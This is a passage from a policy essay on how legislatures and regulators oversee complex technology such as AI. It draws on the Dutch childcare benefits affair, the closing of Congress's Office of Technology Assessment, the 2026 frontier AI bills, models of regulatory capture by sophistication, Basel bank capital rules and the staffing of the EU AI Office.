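These figures are invented, but they illustrate two possible remedies. An office that collected all 25 letters might see the pattern. A clerk who read 100 randomly chosen refusals would have a better than 99 per cent chance of drawing at least one wrong decision, but she could recognise it only if the file contained enough information. For this kind of harm, checking a small sample can take less work than relying on complaints.

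Real letters also compete with many others. Congress received more than 300 million emails from outside in 2011, according to its research service (cited in Graves and Schuman, 2020, *Science, Technology, and Democracy*). That is about 1,500 a day for each member. Even when somebody reads a complaint, an individual legislator still has to decide to intervene, as Hall and Miler (2008) point out.

Oversight that relies on complaints is weakest against rare and severe failures, because nobody can complain about a disaster before it happens. Laws that require AI developers to report dangerous incidents themselves partly fill this gap.

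### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch parliament received complaints about the childcare allowance but took years to learn what they meant. The tax authority has paid parents this allowance since 2005, while the social affairs ministry is responsible for the policy. If a parent left out a signature or paid less than her full share of the childcare costs, the authority could demand the whole year's allowance back.

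In an invented example, childcare costs €12,000 a year, the allowance covers €10,800 and the parent owes the remaining €1,200. She pays only €1,000, and because she is €200 short, the authority reclaims the whole €10,800. If it decides that she acted with malice or gross negligence, it refuses her a personal repayment plan, and she has to repay €450 a month for two years.

DutchNews.nl (2023) reported that thousands of working families were wrongly suspected of fraud and that some had to repay tens of thousands of euros. *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the report of a Dutch House of Representatives inquiry, found that the law did not explicitly require the authority's "all or nothing" approach. In 2009 the government's lawyer had advised assessing each case on its merits, though he thought the strict approach was arguable. The authority chose the strict approach, and the Council of State,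 the highest administrative court, let it stand until October 2019.

Parliament shared the blame. In 2004 the Council of State, which also advises on bills, had recommended a hardship clause allowing officials to depart from the rules in extreme cases. The cabinet refused, in effect because the authority had to operate like a machine. The House considered adding the clause but dropped the idea.

In 2013 the press revealed that a Bulgarian gang had collected Dutch benefits using false addresses, and politicians demanded tougher action. The tax authority formed a team to look for organised fraud, partly at childcare businesses. When officials suspected a business, they could stop the allowances of all the parents who used it before investigating any of them individually. They assumed, without figures to support it, that 80 per cent of these parents were in the wrong and 20 per cent were innocent.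 In 2015 senior officials noted that they should involve politicians in this "dilemma". The item stayed on their action list for a long time and then disappeared.

The House heard much less than officials knew:

| Date | What the House heard or did | What lay behind it |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | The junior finance minister wrote that law-abiding people might, for example, wait longer for their money | Officials went on to stop the allowances of whole groups |
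| September 2017 | In answer to a written question, his successor, Eric Wiebes, said there was no evidence that parents had suffered unnecessarily | The National Ombudsman had described the harm in August, and an internal memo in March had argued for compensation |
| July 2018 | After questions, the social affairs ministry promised to explore smaller repayments | Tax officials had suggested reclaiming only the unpaid share in 2014 |
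| March 2019 | The next junior finance minister, Menno Snel, announced an audit of similar cases | The audit began in September |
| November 2019 | The House insisted that forced collection stop | Snel had known since the summer that it was continuing, and had allowed it |

Wiebes told the inquiry under oath that the 2017 answer had been wrong and "idiotic". Nobody had told him about the March memo. The members had asked a good question less than a month after the Ombudsman's report, but the minister depended on his officials for the answer. Judges had a similar experience. NL Times' *Dutch gov't severely criticized in parliamentary hearings on benefits scandal* (2023) reports that the head of the Council of State's judicial division told a later inquiry that the tax authority had always promised a payment arrangement. In fact, the authority had turned down about two-thirds of requests for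 personal repayment plans on grounds of malice or gross negligence.

Several people outside the ministries exposed the facts. A lawyer, Eva González Pérez, represented many of the parents, and reporters at the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL pursued the story. In parliament, Renske Leijten and Pieter Omtzigt were among the most prominent campaigners for the families, as DutchNews.nl's *Renske Leijten* (2020) recounts. An advisory committee concluded in November 2019 that the tax authority had shown institutional bias. The House set up an inquiry in July 2020, questioned ministers and senior officials under oath for two weeks in November, and published its report in December. The cabinet resigned the following month.

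More than seven years had passed since the authority formed its anti-fraud team, and more than three since the Ombudsman's report. By the access test, much of that delay was avoidable. A competent reader with one family's file, the 2009 legal advice and the March 2017 memo could have explained the huge repayments in a day or two. The split between two ministries was more of a real difficulty. Tax officials said they had raised the problem with social affairs officials, who had no plans to change the law, and neither side put a concrete proposal to the social affairs minister. Poor filing also contributed. The inquiry found substandard information management in every ministry it examined, and even its own reconstruction of events appeared to have gaps.

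Its remit also excluded the part of the affair closest to AI, a self-learning model that used several dozen indicators to select applications for extra checks. The Dutch data protection authority investigated separately and found in 2020 that the model's use of nationality was discriminatory. A parent could complain about losing her allowance, but she probably had no way of knowing that her nationality had counted against her in a model.

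### The staff who can check an answer

The Dutch House needed a special inquiry to test what ministers had told it. A legislature with enough expert staff could test more answers as they arrive, but the US Congress lost many such people after 1994, as the figures that Graves and Schuman collected show:

| Staff | 1994 | Later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| House committees | 1,947 | 1,306 (1996) | −33% |
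| Senate committees | 1,094 | 929 (1996) | −15% |
| House science committee | 92 | 51 (2016) | −45% |
| Government Accountability Office (GAO) | 4,572 | 2,989 (2015) | −35% |
| Congressional Research Service | 835 | 609 (2015) | −27% |
| Congressional Budget Office | 218 | 235 (2015) | +8% |
| House leadership | 112 | 239 (2016) | +113% |

Members' own offices changed less in size, but many of their jobs moved out of Washington. In 1985, 62 per cent of House members' personal staff worked there; by 2005, 49 per cent did. District staff mostly help constituents, which may make them good at noticing when something has gone wrong, but the move leaves fewer people to trace the cause.

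Congress also closed its only office devoted to explaining technology. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) opened in 1974 and at its peak had a budget of $22 million and about 140 full-time employees. It produced about 750 reports, according to *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer. A major study took 18 months on average and drew on outside experts and reviewers. The office set out the options and their likely effects and left the choice to members of Congress, which is close to the role that Dewey wanted for experts.

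A new Republican majority in Congress stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in November 1995. Some Republicans thought the office leaned left, but Graves and Schuman judge that symbolism mattered far more. A witness from the conservative Heritage Foundation told a committee that the office did "good work and useful work", but he wanted to abolish it so that Republicans would have the moral authority to make larger cuts elsewhere. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican who defended the office, said that one OTA study had saved $368 million on government computers, more than sixteen times the office's peak annual budget.

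The office had weaknesses too. Only committee chairs and the office's director and governing board could request a study, so ordinary members had to persuade one of them. Today, by the time an 18-month study of a particular AI model was finished, the developer would have long since replaced the model.

GAO, which audits government programmes for Congress, has taken over part of this work. GAO's *Science and Technology* (2025) says its science team grew from 49 people in 2019 to a projected 175 in 2025, more than OTA had on its permanent staff. The team had published 32 technology assessments and 53 two-page explainers, and in 2024 it gave Congress over 90 technical consultations. But the team's expertise ranges from microbiology to aerospace engineering, so only some of it concerns AI. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, told Transformer that the team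 was "better than nothing" but not a full replacement for OTA.

In 2025 the House Appropriations Committee proposed cutting GAO's budget from about $812 million to $415 million. Congress rejected the cut and left the budget unchanged in the law that ended that autumn's government shutdown. Even so, the possibility of such a cut gives GAO some reason to be careful about whom it offends.

Germany kept its equivalent of OTA. The Karlsruhe Institute of Technology has run the office for the federal parliament since 1990, and a parliamentary committee decides what it studies. Transformer reports that the office published a study of generative AI within six months of ChatGPT's release, one of the first parliamentary studies of the subject in any country. An assessment office can evidently work faster than OTA did on average, at least on a general introduction. It is much harder to establish whether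 the study improved German legislators' decisions.

### Learning from the companies

Companies supply much of the knowledge about AI that Congress lacks. Samuel Hammond, an AI policy specialist at a Washington think tank, told Transformer that staff often come to him with little more than "my boss wants to do something on AI". Company-sponsored briefings can be accurate and useful, since developers know things about their models that no outsider does, but the companies choose the topics. Hammond gives the example of a chip company, which has plenty of chip experts but also earns money from the sales that Congress may restrict.

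Meta spent $26 million on lobbying in 2025, Google $16.5 million, and Anthropic and OpenAI $6 million between them, according to disclosures that Transformer cites. The total of $48.5 million is slightly more than OTA's last annual budget, which was about $45 million at today's prices. The comparison is rough because Meta and Google lobby on many subjects besides AI. *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI* (Moran, 2026) cites research by the campaign group Issue One that found six of the largest technology companies together employ one lobbyist for every 1.5 members of Congress, or more than 350 in total.

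Lobbyists' money and numbers do not show that they mislead anyone. A legislator can also check one company's claims with another that has different interests, for example by asking a firm that sells models about the claims of a firm that makes chips. This fails when the whole industry would prefer that a question went unanswered, such as who labelled its training data. Kosar thinks legislators need a broker who can help them understand "what they're not being told". Fellowships that place technologists in congressional offices may supply such people, although critics say too many of the programmes have links to the industry.

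### Giving the technical questions to an agency

A legislature can also write a law that leaves the technical judgements to specialists. Three federal bills on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) took this approach in late 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to oversee evaluations of advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones. None was law by early December.

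| Bill | Who would test the models | What it would demand |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Models that meet government safety standards, with possible limits on how fast their capabilities grow |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Government approval before release |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards |

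The bills also leave stronger state laws in place. The first version of the FRONTIER Act, in July, had aimed for uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Keeping the state laws means companies deal with more regulators, but it also creates more places where somebody may notice a problem.

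The SAFE AI Act would require the agency to understand the most. The agency's evaluators would test models before companies used them internally and before release, and the agency could require minimum levels of human oversight of AI research. The sponsors were still asking experts for comments when they published an outline in November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)).

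An agency can revise a technical test every few months, which Congress cannot realistically do with a statute. It can also build up knowledge that no committee has time to acquire. In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) argue for an expert agency that covers competition and data protection as well as safety. As an example of what happens without one, they describe how the Commerce Department used export controls in June 2026 to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, then lifted the restriction within weeks after informal negotiations. Outsiders had little chance to learn which evidence had changed the officials' minds.

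Delegating oversight to an agency reduces what legislators have to understand, but they still have to judge whether the agency is doing its job. That is easier than judging every developer separately, provided the agency has enough staff. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) said of one proposal that a pre-release check is only as binding as the capacity of the federal body doing the testing allows.

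A change in American law has made this kind of delegation harder to write. Under the *Chevron* decision of 1984, courts accepted the responsible agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court overturned that rule in June 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Judges must now decide for themselves what the statute means, though they may consider the agency's view. In dissent, Justice Elena Kagan argued that Congress often leaves technical gaps for experts to fill and that judges lack the experts' knowledge.

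Suppose a law lets an agency block any model that poses an "unreasonable danger", and the agency blocks one because the model can do most of its developer's research unaided. The company objects that fast research is not a danger as the law uses the word. Before a 2024 court ruling, the agency would have won that point if its reading of the law was reasonable. Now it wins only if the judge thinks its reading is the best one. Courts would still give considerable weight to the agency's findings about what the model did in tests, because the ruling did not end deference on questions of fact.

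Congress can still give an agency discretion by saying so clearly. The draft SAFE AI Act would let the agency make companies maintain "specified levels of meaningful human oversight", which suggests that the agency would set those levels. A court would check that the agency stayed within its powers and gave good reasons. A legislator therefore has to understand the subject well enough to say which decisions she is handing over. *Loper Bright* was a dispute over whether a fisheries agency could make herring boats pay for the government observers they carried, so a bill that puts government evaluators inside AI companies should presumably say who pays them.

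The ruling also makes it riskier to regulate AI with old laws. Ramzanali and Lenhart use "regulatory debt" for the problems that build up when governments rely on statutes written for other purposes. An agency that stretches such a statute to cover AI can no longer expect a court to accept its interpretation just because it is reasonable.

Deference also has dangers, as the Dutch affair shows. For years the Council of State accepted the tax authority's strict reading of the childcare law, and the authority took those rulings as permission to continue. If the court had interpreted the statute independently in 2010, it might have spared many families harm, though it might also have reached the same strict reading.

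### Checking whether the rule works

Legislators should decide in advance what to count when they write a rule. In 2013 the Dutch tax authority received €25 million for extra checks, on the understanding that it would recover that sum every year by paying out fewer incorrect benefits. It ran its benefits department on this basis until 2019. By that measure, money reclaimed from an innocent parent counted as a success. The Dutch House of Representatives would have learned more from the number of families who had to repay a full year's allowance, the size of the mistakes involved, and the number of decisions upheld on appeal.

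Congressional hearings seem to have some effect on agencies. Feinstein, in *Congress in the Administrative State*, examined more than 14,000 failings by American agencies and found that those Congress had taken up in hearings were 18.5 per cent less likely to recur. Committees choose which failings to examine, so part of the difference may reflect those choices rather than the effect of the hearings. He also found that hearings tend to take place when Congress can credibly threaten to legislate, which suggests that agencies respond to more than embarrassment.

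Elections interrupt this work. After the childcare report, the Dutch House ordered a second inquiry into the government's wider fight against fraud. Eight members held the hearings and drafted the conclusions, but only three remained to finish the report after the new parliament took its seats in December 2023 (Dutch House of Representatives, *Blind voor mens en recht*, 2024). Permanent staff can preserve what departing members have learned, which was part of OTA's value to Congress.

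The SAFE AI Act's emergency powers would start almost immediately, but most of its other measures would not take effect for 18 months. Congress could use that time to collect figures on incidents and test results. Without them, it would have nothing to compare later figures with.

### Whether legislators lack the will

Some people think Congress understands enough but doesn't act. In interviews for *An aging Congress attempts to regulate AI without using it* (Otterbein, Solender and Kight, 2026), more than two dozen members of Congress and governors said they had never or rarely used AI. Critics thought this disqualified them. Frank Pallone, a senior House Democrat, replied in a statement, "You don't need to do drugs like heroin to know they should be regulated." He has a point, because chatting with an AI assistant would teach a legislator very little about how a welfare office scores claims.

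House committees approved 11 AI bills in the summer of 2026, but none had reached a vote of the full House by September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Three more AI bills in the Senate had no timetable for a vote (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). Members had enough expertise to write these bills, so what is missing seems to be the will to act. Kosar makes a similar argument about staffing, since Congress decides how much to fund its support offices and apparently doesn't want to fund them more. The closure of the Office of Technology Assessment fits this view best, because some who wanted to abolish it admitted that its work was good.

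The bills of late 2026 also support this view. Hashim and colleagues note that vague calls for action on AI became detailed legislation within a few months. Congress had not rebuilt its expert staff in that time. Its members were responding to incidents, industry warnings and anxious voters.

Legislators who fail to agree do not always lack the will to act. *The Fight to Rein In AI Is Dividing Washington* (Nix, 2026) reported that lawmakers under pressure to act were finding little agreement on what to do, and better evidence might settle some of those disputes. Senator Adam Schiff, who sponsors the MONITOR Act, blames both a lack of knowledge and a lack of will. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), he doubted that all his colleagues had been learning about the dangers and said that Congress had failed to act on social media.

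Once the Dutch House had the facts, it forced the government to stop collecting the debts, then set up an inquiry that reported within six months. House members and ministers had been just as determined in 2013, when they wanted the authorities to stop benefit fraud quickly. In response, the tax authority took a year's allowance from parents who had forgotten a signature.

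## How regulators come to depend on the firms they supervise

The people who oversaw the Dutch tax authority knew less about the childcare allowance than the authority did. Agencies that regulate private companies have a similar problem, because the companies know more than they do. If a legislature leaves the technical questions about AI to an agency, the agency has to rely on the developers, who have most of the answers.

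Political scientists use the term "regulatory capture" when an industry comes to control the body that regulates it. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) defines it as regulation that an industry deliberately and repeatedly directs away from the public interest and towards its own. The familiar form involves favours, such as a well-paid job for an official who leaves office.

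Weber (2012), in *Structural Regulation as Antidote to Complexity Capture*, describes how even honest officials can come to depend on the industry they supervise. People can process only so much information, so officials who supervise something very complex rely on the industry to tell them what is going on. A bigger budget would narrow the gap between what officials can process and what they need to know, but would not close it. Weber argues that officials who refuse the industry's information may do no better, because they then have to write ever more detailed rules that are arbitrary and hard to follow.

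### Arguments drawn from an urn

Capture by sophistication occurs when a regulator defers to a firm because she cannot follow its arguments and will not admit it. The economist Martin Hellwig coined the term for what he thought had happened in banking. *Regulatory Capture by Sophistication* (Hakenes and Schnabel, 2013) models the idea mathematically.

In their example, a good bank has a 0.2 chance of a crisis and a bad bank has a 0.8 chance. Each bank knows which kind it is, but the regulator knows only that half of all banks are good. Tighter regulation costs society 4.4 units per bank, and a crisis at a loosely regulated bank costs 10. A bank chosen at random has a 0.5 chance of a crisis, so regulating it loosely costs 5 on average, and the regulator prefers tighter regulation. She will regulate a bank loosely only if she thinks it has at least a 0.6 chance of being good. At 0.6, the chance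 of a crisis is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.44, so the expected cost is 4.4 under either loose or tighter regulation.

The bank tries to persuade the regulator with an argument, which the model represents as a ball drawn from an urn. Green balls are arguments against regulation and red balls are arguments for it. The share of green balls equals the bank's chance of success. The bank pays to draw a ball and puts it back if it is red. When it finds a suitable green ball, it shows that one to the regulator, who never learns how many red balls went back. In practice, the balls might be academic studies, or stress tests that estimate how a bank would cope with a shock.

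Each ball also has a complexity from 0 to 1. A bank with a sophistication of 0.7 can read only balls with a complexity up to 0.7. The regulator can, for now, read every ball, but accepts only arguments above some minimum complexity. Raising the minimum leaves fewer usable balls, so every bank has to search longer. This hurts bad banks most because they have so few green balls.

Searching is cheaper for some banks than for others. One draw costs 1 on average, with low costs common and high ones increasingly rare (an exponential distribution). Escaping regulation saves a bank 20, so it searches if it expects to spend less than that. Having seen an acceptable argument, the regulator updates her belief that the bank is good:

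Updated belief = P × G ÷ [P × G + (1 − P) × B]

G = 1 − exp[−g(S − k)R ÷ C]

B = 1 − exp[−b(S − k)R ÷ C]

P is her prior belief, 0.5. G and B are the shares of good and bad banks that find it worth searching, and their success rates are g = 0.8 and b = 0.2. S is the bank's sophistication, k is the minimum complexity, R is the bank's cost of being regulated and C is the average cost of a draw. exp[x] means e, about 2.718, raised to the power x.

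With a minimum of 0.432, the usable band of complexity is 0.7 − 0.432 = 0.268 wide. A good bank finds a usable green ball in about 21 per cent of draws and needs roughly five draws on average, while a bad bank needs about 19. So 98.6 per cent of good banks search, against 65.8 per cent of bad ones, and the updated belief is 0.986 ÷ (0.986 + 0.658) = 0.60. (The priors of 0.5 cancel out.) This just meets her threshold. Other minimums would give different results:

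| Minimum complexity | Good banks that present an argument | Bad banks that present one | Belief that a bank with an argument is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 94% | 0.52 |
| 0.432 | 99% | 66% | 0.60 |
| 0.6 | 80% | 33% | 0.71 |

The regulator might prefer to require a minimum complexity of 0.6 so that she learns more from each argument. But a bank could then bring her an argument of complexity 0.5, and she would find it convincing enough to act on. Hakenes and Schnabel say that she cannot refuse to listen, so the minimum settles where an argument only just persuades her. If banks become more sophisticated, the minimum rises by the same amount. At a sophistication of 0.8, the minimum would be 0.532, and she would have to read harder arguments just to make decisions of the same quality.

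### The regulator who bluffs

Now suppose that half of regulators can read everything and the other half can read arguments only up to a complexity of 0.5. If the less able regulators say so, banks know that harder arguments are useless with them. The band of acceptable complexity moves down to between 0.232 and 0.5, but it is still 0.268 wide. The same banks search and the decisions are just as good, so in this model a regulator's limited understanding does no harm as long as the regulator admits it.

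A regulator who can't follow a firm's argument has a reason not to say so. Her future salary depends on how able people think she is, and an expert would have either accepted the argument or refuted it. Admitting that she can't follow it would show that she isn't an expert, so she accepts it.

Banks take advantage of this. A bank that draws a red ball with a complexity of 0.6 can now show it to the regulator instead of putting it back, with an even chance of meeting one who can't tell that it is red. Experts see that it is red and impose tight rules. Because some banks now bluff instead of searching for a genuine argument, a green ball becomes slightly better evidence, and experts can lower the minimum from 0.432 to 0.327. The bluffing regulator has to copy them, so she accepts arguments between 0.327 and 0.7 but understands less than half of that range.

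By Hakenes and Schnabel's formulas, 500 good banks and 500 bad ones would fare as follows:

| | Expert regulator | Regulator who bluffs |
|---|---|---|
| Good banks left alone | 496 | 499 |
| Bad banks left alone | 331 | 477 |
| Good banks as a share of those left alone | 60% | 51% |

The bluffing regulator has learned almost nothing, since half the banks were good to begin with. Each bank she leaves alone has an expected crisis cost of about 4.9, while regulating it would cost 4.4, so she would have done better to regulate every bank without listening to any of them.

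Yet her career hardly suffers. Before she decides, others think there is a 50 per cent chance that she is an expert. By the same formulas, that chance falls to about 48 per cent if she approves a bank and it survives. If the bank fails, it falls only to about 43 per cent, because experts also approve many bad banks. If she admits that she did not understand the bank, the chance falls to zero.

These numbers only illustrate the mechanism, and two of them are inconsistent, because the model counts the bank's cost of regulation as part of society's cost but the example sets the bank's cost at 20 and society's at 4.4. A more important weakness is the assumption that the regulator accepts the most complex arguments the bank can make. In the basic version this assumption is only a convenience, because a band from 0 to 0.268 would sort banks equally well. The choice of band matters once some regulators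 cannot understand arguments above 0.5, since all of them could understand the lower band and no bank could bluff. A legislature might therefore prevent the problem by ruling that only simple arguments count. Hakenes and Schnabel recommend less sophisticated rules where possible, and Andrew Haldane of the Bank of England made a well-known case for them in 2012. Hakenes and Schnabel also suggest paying regulators enough to attract experts and protecting their careers from this kind of pressure.

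### Learning only what the firm investigates

Regulators can depend on a firm for the evidence they need to supervise it. Nolan McCarty, a political scientist at Princeton, modelled this problem in *The regulation and self-regulation of a complex industry* (2017). In his model, a legislature decides whether to give an agency power over a firm. The agency's officials find it very hard to build their own expertise, so they learn about the subject only by watching the firm regulate itself. McCarty's main result is that the more complex the policy, the more the outcome favours the firm. If the agency and the firm also want different things, the firm puts less effort into regulating itself because it fears that the agency will use the results against it.

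In a hypothetical example, a legislature can leave an AI developer unregulated or have a sympathetic or strict agency oversee it. Without an agency, the developer finds 50 hazards in its model and fixes the 25 that are cheap to fix. A sympathetic agency persuades it to fix 35 of the 50. A strict agency orders it to fix every hazard it finds, so it searches less thoroughly, finds only 30 and fixes them all.

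| | Hazards found | Hazards fixed |
|---|---|---|
| No agency | 50 | 25 |
| Sympathetic agency | 50 | 35 |
| Strict agency | 30 | 30 |

In this example, the legislature should delegate to the sympathetic agency. This looks like capture, but it serves the public better than a strict agency or no agency. If the strict agency frightened the developer into finding only 20 hazards, no agency would be better than a strict one. If instead the strict agency could find ten more hazards with its own staff, it would get 40 fixed and become the best choice. The best choice therefore depends on how much the agency can discover without the firm, and complexity reduces that.

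In *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, Wallach reviews Carpenter and Moss's collection and discusses an earlier version of the model that appeared in it. In that version, firms earn "expertise rents", or advantages from knowing what others don't, and a legislature may end up preferring an agency that sympathises with the firms it regulates. Wallach doubts two assumptions that produce these results, namely that an agency could learn the true effects of a rule if it spent enough money, and that firms fully understand the harm they cause.

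The second assumption looks particularly weak for AI, as Anthropic's misconfigured cybersecurity tests suggest. An agency that watched the company closely would have missed the same problems the company missed. But a firm that does not understand its own product has a smaller advantage over its regulator than McCarty assumes, and an agency that ran its own experiments might catch up fairly quickly.

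### The banks' own risk models

Hellwig had in mind a change in the standards that the Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank supervisors, sets for how much capital banks should have. Capital is the part of a bank's funding that absorbs losses before depositors and other lenders lose anything. Under the first standard, Basel I, the committee fixed the capital ratios. A 1996 amendment let banks use their own models to calculate the risk of losses on traded assets, and Basel II extended this approach to credit risk, the risk that borrowers will not repay.

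Suppose a bank has €100 billion of assets and must hold capital equal to 8 per cent of its assets after weighting them for risk. If the weights average 100 per cent, it needs €8 billion. If the bank's own model estimates a lower risk and the average weight falls to 25 per cent, it needs only €2 billion. A 2 per cent fall in the value of its assets would then wipe out its capital. Hakenes and Schnabel report that the new approaches allowed banks to reduce their capital to as little as 2 per cent of unweighted assets before the financial crisis.

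In the 1990s, banking lobbyists argued that the rules lagged well behind the banks' own methods of managing risk. The argument was persuasive because it was partly true. But supervisors could understand and check a fixed ratio much more easily than a bank's internal model, and banks paid enough to hire people who knew more about such models than the supervisors did.

It is less certain that supervisors were pretending to understand what they approved. Hellwig thought the techniques impressed them so much that they forgot that a bank's managers and the public want different things. Weber would say that they depended on the banks for information. Hakenes and Schnabel say only that regulators quite possibly did not want to admit how far behind they were. All three explanations would lead to the same approvals, so the approvals cannot show which is right. Interviews with the supervisors might,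 though few people would volunteer that they had approved something they did not understand.

The access test gives a mixed result. Complexity did make the models hard to check, because nobody can compare an estimate of a once-in-a-thousand-years loss with experience when the bank's records go back only a few decades. But a supervisor could have divided the bank's capital by its total assets in a minute and seen how little room for error it had. Even a supervisor who could not judge the model could have asked whether capital of 2 per cent of assets was enough if the model was wrong.

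After the crisis, reformers disagreed about whether to change the banks or the agencies. *Complexity, capacity, and capture* (2013), McCarty's chapter in the same collection, describes one group that wanted to break up large banks and separate their activities, and another that thought such intervention would be useless or harmful. Congress largely took a middle course in the Dodd-Frank Act, which left the structure of finance alone and gave agencies more capacity and powers.

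Basel III, the international banking standard that followed Basel II, adjusted the risk weights but still left banks and rating agencies to assess much of the risk. Large financial firms also had to write "living wills", plans for how the authorities could wind them up in an orderly way, so regulators again depended on documents the firms had prepared. Weber thought these reforms kept the conditions that had caused the trouble. He preferred to simplify essential parts of finance, such as payments and savings, so that regulators could oversee them effectively.

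### Looking for capture in real agencies

Capture by sophistication is very hard to detect because an approval looks the same in the file whether an official checked the argument or accepted it without checking. Hakenes and Schnabel do not test their model against data. Claims of other kinds of capture are common, but Carpenter and Moss complain that many rest on little more than a suspicious story.

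Scholars have long cited an 1892 letter as evidence that regulators come to share the views of the firms they supervise. In it, Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general of the United States, advised a railroad president not to seek the repeal of the law behind the Interstate Commerce Commission, because the commission would increasingly take the railroads' view. As Carpenter and Moss point out, the letter proves only that Olney expected this to happen.

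They would ask anyone alleging capture to define the public interest in terms that others could dispute, and to show that policy moved away from it towards the industry's interest. The accuser would also have to show that the industry deliberately pushed for the change and was effective enough to have caused a good part of it. They think the Civil Aeronautics Board, which used to decide which American airlines could fly which routes, comes closest to meeting this standard, but they consider the proof incomplete even in that case.

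They also distinguish between strong capture, where the public would be better off abolishing or completely replacing the regulation, and weak capture, where industry influence reduces the regulation's benefits but does not eliminate them. The studies in their collection found limits on industry influence at every agency they examined. The bluffing regulator in Hakenes and Schnabel's example would barely be a case of weak capture, because the average social cost per bank is about 4.92 under her and 5 with no regulation, before counting what the banks spend on finding arguments.

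Industry influence sometimes explains less of an agency's behavior than it appears to. The Minerals Management Service oversaw offshore drilling before the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, and its staff had accepted bribes and lavish gifts. According to Wallach, the political scientist Christopher Carrigan found that the agency's eagerness to open the Gulf of Mexico to drilling matched a broad public consensus at the time. Honest officials might therefore have made the same decision.

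Statistical studies have a similar difficulty. Susan Webb Yackee examined US Department of Transportation rules from 2002 to 2005 and inferred capture where an industry took part far more than others and consistently got its way. Wallach objects that her data cannot distinguish a business that controls an agency from one that has the better argument. Telling them apart would require rereading the arguments. Outside specialists could do this for a random sample of old approvals, checking whether the reasoning holds up and whether the file shows signs that staff tested it. A high rate of bad arguments that nobody had questioned would be good evidence for Hakenes and Schnabel's account.

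Critics also object that both models assume firms and regulators want different things, and that firms have expertise which regulators lack. *Beyond regulatory capture*, a study of the standards that protect the American power grid from cyberattack, argues that people create expertise through their dealings with one another and that their values shape it, so it does not exist ready-made outside politics. If so, a regulator who avoided the grid's engineers for fear of capture might never learn enough to write a sensible standard.

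That is a good reason for regulators and engineers to work together, but it does not show that close cooperation produces better rules. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar's chapter in Carpenter and Moss's collection offers more direct support. Cuéllar studied three cases in which public health agencies imposed rules that an industry strongly opposed, and he attributes the agencies' success to their reputations for neutral, scientific competence. Wallach disputes the choice of cases because one of them, an attempt to regulate tobacco as a drug, had critics who were independent of the tobacco companies. Still, it seems unlikely that an agency without expertise could have won any of those fights.

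### Five measures of an AI regulator

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) identifies three conditions that make capture more likely: rapid innovation, a large gap between what industry and regulators know, and resources concentrated in a few firms. AI meets all three. This does not prove that any particular AI regulator has been captured, but it is a reason to examine each one's regulatory capacity, meaning the staff, skills, legal powers, access and money it has to understand and control what it regulates.

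| Measure | What to ask | A warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | How many people work on each developer or model? | One person covers several developers |
| Skills | Can they repeat a developer's test and find its mistakes? | No file ever records that an official did not understand something |
| Access | Do they run their own tests, or read the developer's? | The developer chooses all the evidence |
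| Powers | Can they demand answers, delay a release or impose a fine? | They depend on the developer's goodwill |
| Money | Who pays for the work, and can the agency match industry salaries? | Experienced staff keep leaving for the firms |

Hakenes and Schnabel's urn example shows how much a regulator gains from direct access. When the bank chose which ball to show, one green ball raised the belief that the bank was good from 0.5 to only 0.60. If the regulator drew from the urn herself, a green ball would raise it to 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.2) = 0.80, and a second green ball would raise it to 0.94. A red ball, which the bank would never have shown her, would lower it to 0.20. An AI regulator gains a similar advantage by choosing and running her own tests on a model instead of relying on the firm's safety report, because even a long and frank report contains only what the firm chose to include.

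Agencies often hire people with the right skills from the industry, which carries its own risk. James Kwak, another contributor to the collection, uses the term "cultural capture" for officials who identify with the people they regulate or defer to them because of their status. This can happen without any payment. An evaluator who used to work at an AI company may understand its reports better than her colleagues do but be slower to suspect them. Pairing her with a colleague from another field, such as aviation safety, could help. The agency could also let staff return documents marked "not understood, please resubmit" as an ordinary part of their work. If everyone did this, returning a document would not make one person look less competent, which would remove the penalty that makes Hakenes and Schnabel's regulator bluff.

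Firms that fund an agency can influence it, even when their money pays for more staff. Pharmaceutical companies pay fees towards the US Food and Drug Administration's reviews of their drugs. According to Wallach, Carpenter is sympathetic to the view that the agency's reliance on these fees has let the industry shape the discussion about drug regulation, and that this has led to hurried and lax reviews. A legislature that wanted AI developers to pay for their own oversight could charge them a general levy, so that no developer's fee depended on how fast the agency approved its model.

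### The EU AI Office

The European Commission's AI Office has strong powers but few staff to use them. On 2 August 2026 it gained the authority to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the office can demand documents, carry out evaluations and request access to models, and that companies that do not comply risk fines of up to 3 per cent of their global turnover.

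The evaluation unit had 36 people when the powers took effect, one for each of the 36 developers that Cen and colleagues chose as the starting point for their supply-chain map. If each developer released a new model every three months, and each official worked only on these models for 220 days a year, the unit could spend 55 working days on each model. This might be enough to read the documents carefully and do some testing, but probably not to handle a dispute with a company that has hundreds of researchers. A staff of 160, which some have called for, would raise the figure to about 244 days. Officials would have less time than this in practice because they also have meetings and correspondence, but the unit could spend longer on the riskiest models by concentrating on them.

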